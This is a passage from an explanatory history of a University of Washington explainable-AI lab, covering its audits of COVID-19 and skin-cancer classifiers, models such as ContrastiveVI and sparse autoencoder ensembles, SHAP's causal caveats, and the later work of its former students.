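Testing at an outside hospital can also miss a shortcut. Men made up a larger share of the positive cases in both datasets, and networks could learn to tell a patient's sex from an X-ray with an AUC of about 0.95 or higher, even at outside hospitals. A network that used sex as a clue would therefore seem to work in new places. Relying on the direction of the X-ray beam would instead make a network do worse on the other dataset, because the pattern was reversed. The beam passed from front to back in 26% of GitHub-COVID images and 40% of the American negatives, but in 58% of the Valencia positives and only 5% of the Valencia negatives.

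DeGrave and colleagues judged that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease, but they did not measure the share. For example, they showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex, but not how much the COVID-19 classifiers used it.

Better data improved performance on outside images. The team trained a network on positive and negative X-rays from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. This dataset had about a twentieth as many images as the first Valencia dataset, but the AUC on outside images rose from 0.70 to 0.80. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, also suggests that data quality matters. It found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

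Several developers of the earlier systems had published their own attribution maps without noticing any shortcuts, but each had shown maps for only one to three X-rays. In its next audit, the lab examined far more images and brought in doctors to interpret them.

### Asking dermatologists what changed

Attribution maps, which highlight the important regions of an image, are poorly suited to images of skin cancer. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep*, Lee explained that the relevant signs can overlap and often consist of textures and tones, which these maps do not capture. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used counterfactual images, which are generated by altering an image just enough to change a classifier's output. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work in December 2023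 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

The team audited how well five classifiers tell melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model whose developers had compared it to dermatologists. ModelDerm is also academic, and European regulators approved a later version. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps whose networks the team extracted. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is a smaller imitation of the winning entry in a 2020 competition.

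For each classifier, the team trained one image generator on 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and another on 889 ordinary photographs. The generator *G* takes an image *x* and a target *c* from 0 to 9, where 0 asks for the most benign output and 9 for the most malignant. If *f* is the classifier, whose output runs from 0 to 1, training pushes the generator towards

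$$f\bigl(G(x,c)\bigr) \approx \frac{c}{10} + 0.05 \qquad\text{and}\qquad G\bigl(G(x,c'),\,c_x\bigr) \approx x$$

The first condition makes the classifier give the requested output. The second requires the generator to be able to undo its changes when given *cₓ*, the target that matches the classifier's output for the original image. This keeps the new image close to the original. A separate network enforces the third condition, that the new image must look real.

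The team changed this last condition from an earlier version of the method, which compared a generated "malignant" image only with real images that the classifier labeled malignant. If those images often contained a ruler, the generator might add one even if rulers didn't affect the classifier's output. Comparing the generated image with all real images avoided this problem.

The team generated a benign and a malignant version of each original image. They kept a pair only if the classifier put the two versions on opposite sides of its decision threshold and two dermatologists found no obvious flaws in either. To compare the five classifiers fairly, they used the same 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs as the originals for each one.

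The dermatologists then examined the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier was involved or which image it had called malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and wrote down every difference they saw. After each dermatologist had reviewed 100 pairs, the team grouped their descriptions into a list of attributes to speed up the remaining reviews, but the dermatologists could still add new attributes.

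Finally, the team counted. For classifier *k*, attribute *a* and direction *d* (more common in the benign or the malignant version), the score is

$$S_{k,a,d} = \frac{1}{|E|\,|I|}\sum_{e \in E}\sum_{i \in I} s_{e,k,a,d,i}$$

*E* is the set of dermatologists, *I* is the set of image pairs, and *s* is 1 if dermatologist *e* noted that difference in pair *i* and 0 otherwise. The team counted an attribute as pointing towards melanoma only if the dermatologists saw more of it in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one, and applied the reverse rule for attributes pointing towards benign.

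| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Yes |
| Irregular network of pigment | Towards melanoma for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | Not in diagnostic guidelines, but may indicate sun damage |
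| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma in photographs | No |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | No, probably lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma in photographs | No |

A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, so all five relied at least partly on something a dermatologist would look at. Scanoma wrongly flagged a dark lesion with an irregular pigment network, but the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. But Scanoma also flagged a harmless lesion partly because the skin around it lacked a net-like texture. The audit can show that a classifier links a feature to melanoma, but not how it learned the link. Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford dermatologist who led the study with Lee, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering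 into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier might link hair to melanoma because many melanomas in its training data happened to be on hairy skin.

The team checked the finding about pinkness without a generator, using software to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and leave everything else unchanged. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, consistent with the dermatologists' counts. This strongly supports the finding about pinkness, but most other attributes, such as pigment networks, are too difficult to alter separately.

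Darker surrounding skin is potentially more serious, but it is harder to interpret because in the generated images it could reflect either a darker-skinned patient or a darker photograph. According to the preprint, the audit had revealed how bias against dark skin might arise. DeGrave's thesis is more cautious, because the results of further experiments with image brightness depended on the method used.

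The method can show that a classifier depends on a feature only if the generator varies that feature. The team thought their generators might rarely change a lesion's size, for example, so the audit could miss a classifier that depends on size. Rare features, such as stitches, hardly appeared in the images. The team also chose how strongly to penalise changes, relaxing the penalty until the differences were visible.

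A dermatologist then has to notice the change and be able to name it. The two dermatologists usually agreed on which way an attribute shifted a classifier's prediction, but not on how often the attribute appeared. The counts are therefore good evidence of which cues mattered and in which direction, but not of how much. They also treat attributes one at a time, so they cannot show whether a classifier uses a cue only in combination with another.

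Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which version looked malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma, so agreement with doctors does not guarantee accuracy. All five classifiers did poorly on the one set of images that none of them could have seen in training.

### Models built around a question

While some students in the lab audited finished models, others built specific requirements into models from the start. Gabriel Erion's framework CoAI (cost-aware AI) is meant for emergencies, where every measurement takes time. It uses attributions to estimate how much each measurement contributes to a model's predictions, weighs that against the time needed to obtain it, and selects a set of measurements that fits a given time limit.

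ContrastiveVI, by Ethan Weinberger, Chris Lin and Lee, addresses a problem similar to the one in the COVID-19 data, where signs of disease were mixed with differences between hospitals. Biologists often compare gene activity in individual drug-treated and untreated cells. But the cells also differ in type, origin and stage of growth, and these differences can hide the drug's effect. Earlier models summarised all the variation in a single set of hidden variables.

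ContrastiveVI, published in *Nature Methods* in 2023, represents each cell with two sets of variables. The shared variables describe variation found in both treated and control cells, and the salient variables describe variation found only in treated or diseased cells. A separate neural network estimates each set. The model reconstructs a treated cell's gene activity from both sets, but for control cells it fixes the salient variables at zero, so the shared variables have to capture the ordinary differences between cells.

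The Allen School's *Distinctions with a difference* describes a test on two dozen cancer cell lines treated with idasanutlin, a drug that activates a tumour-suppressing protein only in cells whose TP53 gene has no mutation. In the shared variables, cells grouped by cell line, with treated and control cells mixed together. In the salient variables, cells with a working TP53 gene separated from those with a mutated one, and the mutated lines mixed together. Biologists already knew the drug works this way, so the result is a good check of the method. The salient variables also separated some of the unmutated lines from each other, and further analysis found four genes that contributed to the difference, a hypothesis for biologists to test.

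The separation depends on the control cells. If they were sequenced on a different day from the treated cells, the effect of the day could look like an effect of the drug, much as a side marker on an X-ray looked like a sign of COVID-19.

Weinberger (2025) concluded in *Structured Deep Generative Models for Exploring the Single Cell Landscape* that different scientific questions need differently structured models. Researchers outside the lab have also used the model's shared variables. *Disease-associated loci share properties with response eQTLs under common environmental exposures* split variation into 30 shared and 30 treatment-specific variables, then used the shared ones to trace how cells develop regardless of treatment.

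### Looking inside language models

ContrastiveVI's designers chose what each set of variables would represent. Most neural networks aren't designed this way, and their internal representations, the numbers they compute between input and output, are hard to interpret directly. For his thesis, DeGrave considered a method that looks for human concepts in these representations, such as the asymmetry of a lesion. He decided against it, partly because of doubts about its assumption that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers.

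A sparse autoencoder also describes a representation using directions, but nobody has to name the concepts in advance. It is a network trained to rewrite an internal representation as a few active features that people may be able to interpret. It approximates a representation **a** as

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

Each **f**ᵢ is a feature, a direction the autoencoder has learned, *cᵢ* is how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is the same for every input. There are more features than numbers in the representation, but training keeps most of the *cᵢ* at zero for any one input. People or language models then try to describe what a feature represents, based on the text that activates it.

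Other researchers had found that two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, even if only their random starting weights differ. A single autoencoder therefore captures only some of the possible features, and retraining it may produce others. Gadgil, Lin and Lee combined several autoencoders in two ways in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in 2026.

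Naive bagging trains *J* autoencoders from different starting weights and averages their reconstructions. If *gⱼ* is the *j*th autoencoder, the result is

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j(\mathbf{a})$$

Averaging reduces random errors, but the autoencoders may learn many of the same features. Boosting instead trains them in sequence, each on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct:

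$$\mathbf{r}_1 = \mathbf{a}, \qquad \mathbf{r}_{j+1} = \mathbf{r}_j - g_j(\mathbf{r}_j), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j(\mathbf{r}_j)$$

In both cases, the combined model's features are simply all the features of its members.

The main tests used three small language models: GELU-1L, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2-2B. The largest, Gemma 2-2B, has about two billion parameters. Gadgil, Lin and Lee combined eight autoencoders and compared the combination with one large autoencoder that had the same total number of features. Explained variance measures how well the features reconstruct the representation. Stability measures how closely each feature matches its nearest equivalent from another training run. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

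| Language model | Method | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | One large autoencoder | 0.946 | 0.372 |
| | Naive bagging | 0.895 | 0.745 |
| | Boosting | 0.961 | 0.707 |
| Pythia-160M | One large autoencoder | 0.987 | 0.204 |
| | Naive bagging | 0.929 | 0.731 |
| | Boosting | 0.998 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 2-2B | One large autoencoder | 0.948 | 0.268 |
| | Naive bagging | 0.974 | 0.633 |
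| | Boosting | 0.995 | 0.583 |

Boosting beat the large autoencoder on both measures for all three models. The gain in stability matters most for anyone who wants to audit a model. The drawback of boosting is that the eight autoencoders have to run one after another, both in training and in use.

Better reconstruction did not make the features much more useful. One test, on the even smaller model Pythia-70M, was a text version of the shortcut problem. Gadgil and colleagues, who cited the COVID-19 study as motivation, trained a classifier to identify people's professions from short biographies in which, for example, the professors were men and the nurses were women. They then switched off the 20 features most related to gender and retrained the classifier. The score is 0 if the classifier did not improve on balanced data, and 1 if it did as well as one trained on balanced data from the start.

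For professors and nurses, boosting scored 0.066 and the large autoencoder 0.047. Boosting also scored highest for the other three pairs of professions, but the scores were even lower. So the best method removed less than 7% of the damage done by the biased data. Naive bagging did worse than the large autoencoder on all four pairs, possibly because it had learned several copies of the gender features and 20 features were too few to cover them. When the task was to detect a topic, language or sentiment from a single feature, the combined autoencoders had at most a small advantage.

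### The lab's programme in 2026

The AIMS Lab's stated aims in 2026 include making foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) easier to interpret and control. The lab also wants to build explainable AI agents that make scientific discoveries on their own. In biology, it is looking for the early cellular causes of Alzheimer's disease, the molecular causes of ageing, and ways to counter them.

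The lab still works on auditing clinical AI, and in 2025 Chanwoo Kim, Gadgil and Lee published a review of transparency in medical AI. DeGrave's thesis gives some reasons why devices still need auditing after regulators approve them. Most medical AI devices on the American market were approved as substantially equivalent to an existing device, which in many cases contained no AI. Developers tested most of them on past records, sometimes apparently using only data from the same source as the training set. The COVID-19 networks had an AUC above 0.99 on test data from the same source as their training data.

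## Where the researchers went and what they kept working on, 2019 to 2026

Most of the students who built the lab's methods have since left. The table lists their later posts and how their new work relates to their work in the lab. The source for the three doctors' posts is the University of Washington's *MSTP Alumni*, a directory of people who trained in its MD-PhD programme. The sources for Lundberg's time at Google DeepMind and Covert's job at OpenAI are undated copies of their personal websites.

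| Researcher | After the lab | Relation to the lab's work |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Lundberg | Microsoft Research, then Google DeepMind; at Microsoft AI by 2025 | Continued its methods at first, then some of its questions by other means |
| Ian Covert | Stanford by 2024, then OpenAI | Continued its methods at Stanford; work at OpenAI unconfirmed |
| Gabriel Erion (now Erion Barner) | Medical degree 2023; emergency medicine residency at Beth Israel Deaconess | Clinical training in a field he had built models for |
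| Joseph Janizek | Medical degree 2024; radiology residency at Stanford | Clinical training in a field whose AI he had audited |
| Alex DeGrave | Medical degree 2026; a preliminary year in internal medicine, then dermatology at Stanford | Clinical training in a field whose AI he had audited |
| Nicasia Beebe-Wang | Bayesian Health | Medical prediction |
| Pascal Sturmfels | Doctorate under David Baker, then Vilya | Left explainability |
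| Ethan Weinberger | Doctorate 2025; employer unconfirmed | Machine learning research |

### A warning about causes

Lundberg became a senior researcher at Microsoft Research and kept an affiliate post at the University of Washington. According to Microsoft's page *Scott Lundberg*, he worked there on explainable AI and natural language processing. He and four Microsoft colleagues also wrote a warning to SHAP's users that is now part of the software's documentation. It was online by June 2021, when the blog *What I Read* quoted it.

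In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew the true effect of every feature. They trained a tree model on eight features and computed its SHAP values. The eight features did not include how much a customer needed the product or how many bugs the customer ran into, both of which also influenced renewal.

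The SHAP values suggested that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and that customers offered larger discounts were less likely to. Both patterns are useful for forecasting revenue, but they don't mean that adding bugs or cutting discounts would lead more customers to renew. Customers who need a product use it more, so they find and report more bugs. Salespeople give the biggest discounts to the customers they expect to lose.

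Lundberg had described this problem using the example of protective drugs, which doctors give to the patients they are most worried about. The article goes further and sorts features by what it would take to find their real effects.

| Feature | Effect suggested by SHAP | True effect on renewal | How to find the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive | The ordinary model is enough, because nothing else in the data is related to the economy |
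| Advertising | Positive | None | Adjust for usage and recent upgrades, which drive both advertising and renewal |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | Leave out customer interactions, which calls increase and which take some of the credit |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Run an experiment, because nobody measured customers' need |

For advertising, Dillon and colleagues used a technique called double machine learning. One model predicts the advertising spent on each customer, *tᵢ*, from the other features, *wᵢ*. Another predicts renewal, *yᵢ*, from those same features. In its simplest form, the estimated effect is the slope that relates what the two models failed to predict:

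$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \bigl(t_i-\hat t(w_i)\bigr)\bigl(y_i-\hat y(w_i)\bigr)}{\sum_i \bigl(t_i-\hat t(w_i)\bigr)^2}$$

If advertising worked, customers who received more of it than expected would renew more often than expected. The team found no evidence of this (*p* = 0.85). But when the team applied the technique to discounts, it wrongly estimated a large negative effect, because it can adjust only for measured factors. Giving discounts at random would solve the problem, since a random discount cannot depend on a customer's need.

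A simulation can prove that these mistakes happen but not how often they happen in practice. Still, correlated features and unmeasured influences, which cause the mistakes, are common in medical records and business data.

### From explaining models to controlling them

Lundberg next worked on large language models. One project was Guidance, an open-source library that lets programmers control a model's output. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a programmer needs the answer in a particular format, Guidance can rule out every token that would break that format.

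Guidance also fixes a problem at the end of prompts, using a method Lundberg called token healing. For example, a prompt might end with "http:". In ordinary text, the colon and two slashes of a web address usually form a single token, so a colon token on its own makes the model less likely to generate the slashes. Guidance removes the prompt's last token and has the model generate a new one that starts with the removed text.

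According to *Selected Projects*, a page on Lundberg's website, OpenAI uses the Guidance library for the mode in which its models return data in a fixed structure. Guidance can guarantee the form of an answer, but it does not show why a model produced the content.

Lundberg returned to explanations as a co-author of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 Microsoft study of an early version of GPT-4. The team asked GPT-4 to explain its own answers. The explanations usually fitted the answers, but they often contradicted what the model did with similar inputs. To find these contradictions, the researchers had to change the input and see what happened to the output, which is also how SHAP and the lab's other removal-based methods work.

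At Google DeepMind, Lundberg worked on the coding and reasoning abilities of the Gemini models, which took him away from explainability.

### Choosing the next test

By 2025 Lundberg was at Microsoft AI and working on medicine again. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI systems could work through difficult cases step by step. Lundberg was one of six researchers who contributed equally. Two of the others had also worked on explainability. Marco Tulio Ribeiro had created LIME. According to Microsoft, Harsha Nori had co-founded InterpretML, a toolkit for building and explaining models, and worked on Guidance.

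Nori and colleagues turned 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into interactive exercises. Each starts with a few sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Most medical tests of language models instead supply all the facts at once and ask for a diagnosis.

A language model with access to the full case acts as a gatekeeper, revealing a finding only when asked for it. If the published case does not include a requested test, the gatekeeper generates a fictional result consistent with the rest of the case. In pilot runs it had returned "Not Available", which hinted that the test would not lead toward the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, questioned eight and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

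Another language model marks each diagnosis out of five. A mark of four or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the model's judgments agreed with those of physicians, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for diagnoses by their best AI system and 0.87 for diagnoses by human doctors. The cost of each case is $300 per visit plus the price of the tests at a large American health system.

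The team's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The results below are for MAI-DxO running on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

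| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the advantage over the physicians came from o3. A single panel without a budget cut costs substantially but did not improve o3's accuracy by a statistically significant amount. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone suspected an antibiotic, ordered tests including a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

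The physicians were at a disadvantage in the comparison. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to specialists, and they could not use search engines, reference works or colleagues. They attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. This difference did not favour the AI systems, which tended to do better on the newest cases. None of the patients was healthy, so the team could not measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that was not there.

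The study examines which measurements are worth the time or money they require, a question Lee's lab had also worked on. Erion's CoAI chose a set of measurements to fit a time limit. In 2023 and 2024, Covert, Gadgil, Lee and others published two papers on dynamic feature selection, in which a model chooses what to measure next based on what it has already learned about the patient. MAI-DxO makes this choice through written discussion instead of a formula for the value of information.

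A doctor can read that discussion, but Nori and colleagues did not test whether it accurately reflects what led the model to its diagnosis. They also did not test whether doctors do better with the system's help, as Lundberg had done with Prescience, because the physicians in this study worked alone.

### Learning from bad estimates

Covert stayed closer to the lab's methods. He became a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford under James Zou and Tatsunori Hashimoto, and continued to publish with Lee. FastSHAP, which he had worked on as a student, trained a neural network to produce Shapley values quickly, using a specially designed loss function. In *Stochastic Amortization* (2024), Covert, Kim and colleagues found a simpler way to train such a network, which also works for other kinds of scores.

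The researchers run a fast method such as Kernel SHAP on each training example, but stop long before its estimates become accurate. They train a network to predict these estimates from the examples. The network can be more accurate than the estimates it learns from because similar images tend to have similar scores. If the errors are random, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the network learns something close to their average.

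Let φ(*x*) be the true scores for input *x*, φ̃(*x*) the cheap estimates and φ̂(*x*) the network's predictions. If the estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\hat\phi(x)-\tilde\phi(x)\bigr\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\hat\phi(x)-\phi(x)\bigr\|^2 + N$$

The left side is the error measured during training. The first term on the right is the error that matters, measured against the true scores, and *N* is the amount of noise in the estimates. Training cannot change *N*, so it can reduce the error on the left only by moving the network's output closer to the true scores. More noise slows training but does not change the best answer, whereas bias does change it because the network learns the bias too. As expected, training on a Shapley estimator known to be biased gave poor results in the experiments.

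The main test used photographs divided into 196 patches, with a score for each patch. Covert and colleagues treated the scores from Kernel SHAP with a million samples per image as correct. Even when they trained the network on estimates from just 512 samples, its predictions were much more accurate than those estimates. Overall, the network was about as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, though its training estimates had used about a tenth as many. With equal computing budgets, it was more accurate than running Kernel SHAP separately on each image for collections of 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage was greater for larger collections. Its accuracy was similar to FastSHAP's.

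The approach also worked for data valuation, which scores the examples a model learned from. The Shapley calculation treats these examples as the players and divides the model's accuracy among them. An exact calculation would require retraining the model on every possible subset of the data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, estimates from five samples per example had a correlation of 0.58 with the reference values. The network trained on those estimates reached 0.81, and its scores also identified mislabelled examples better.

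It is hard to know in advance how much computation the estimates need, and training can fail if they are too noisy. The method reduces the computation needed for Shapley values without changing what they mean, so the objections of Kumar, Bilodeau and their colleagues still apply. A data valuation score avoids one of the difficulties, though, because leaving an example out of a training set does not require a replacement.

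Covert's other work at Stanford was more varied. His papers listed in ML Anthology's *Covert, Ian Connick* include a 2024 study of how a training example's value changes with dataset size and a 2025 study of models that combine images and text. On his website, Covert describes himself as a researcher at OpenAI but does not say what he works on there. The copy of the site used here lists his conference reviewing up to 2025, so it dates from that year or later.

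### Hospitals and biotechnology

The three students who became doctors each chose a specialty close to their research. Erion, who had designed CoAI for emergencies, went into emergency medicine. Janizek, who helped expose the shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray classifiers, is training in radiology. DeGrave led the audit of skin cancer classifiers and is entering dermatology at Stanford, where his collaborator Roxana Daneshjou works.

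All three will be able to judge medical AI as users as well as researchers. But residency is mainly clinical training, so their posts alone are weak evidence that they will continue the lab's research. DeGrave has the clearest route to continuing it, because his residency is part of a physician-scientist programme that combines clinical training with research.

Of the researchers who went into industry, Beebe-Wang, at Bayesian Health, is the closest to the lab's clinical work. The company makes software that warns hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating, a task similar to Prescience's. Sturmfels, who had worked with Lundberg and Lee to compare baselines, moved into protein design. He finished his doctorate under David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work in that field, and joined Vilya, a biotechnology company that designs drugs.

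Weinberger, who developed ContrastiveVI with Chris Lin and Lee, co-authored PETRI, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Hugh Chen's current post is unconfirmed, and Lin was apparently still a doctoral student in mid-2026.

### A class of engineers

The lab's ideas also reached companies through teaching. In spring 2022 Covert and Lee taught a course on explainable AI at the University of Washington, with Chen and Lin on the teaching team. Of the 50 participants, 22 worked at Microsoft, six at Amazon, four at Boeing and three at Google, according to an opening slide by Covert and Lee.

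Much of what they learned came from the lab. Lee (2022) taught the three-part description of removal-based explanations as a recipe that many published methods follow. In the game theory lecture, *Shapley values*, Covert and Lee (2022) presented how to remove features and how to estimate the values as two challenges. Lee's students had been working on both since the 2017 SHAP paper.

For the last class, the instructors asked companies for examples of how they used explainable AI. They told the class in *XAI in industry* (Covert and Lee, 2022) that the companies could not share details for legal reasons, and taught regulation, commercial explanation services and medical examples instead.

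The University of Washington now offers explainable AI as a regular graduate course, *CSE574*. Its catalogue entry covers feature attribution, inherently interpretable models, counterfactual and concept-based explanations, and collaboration between people and AI.
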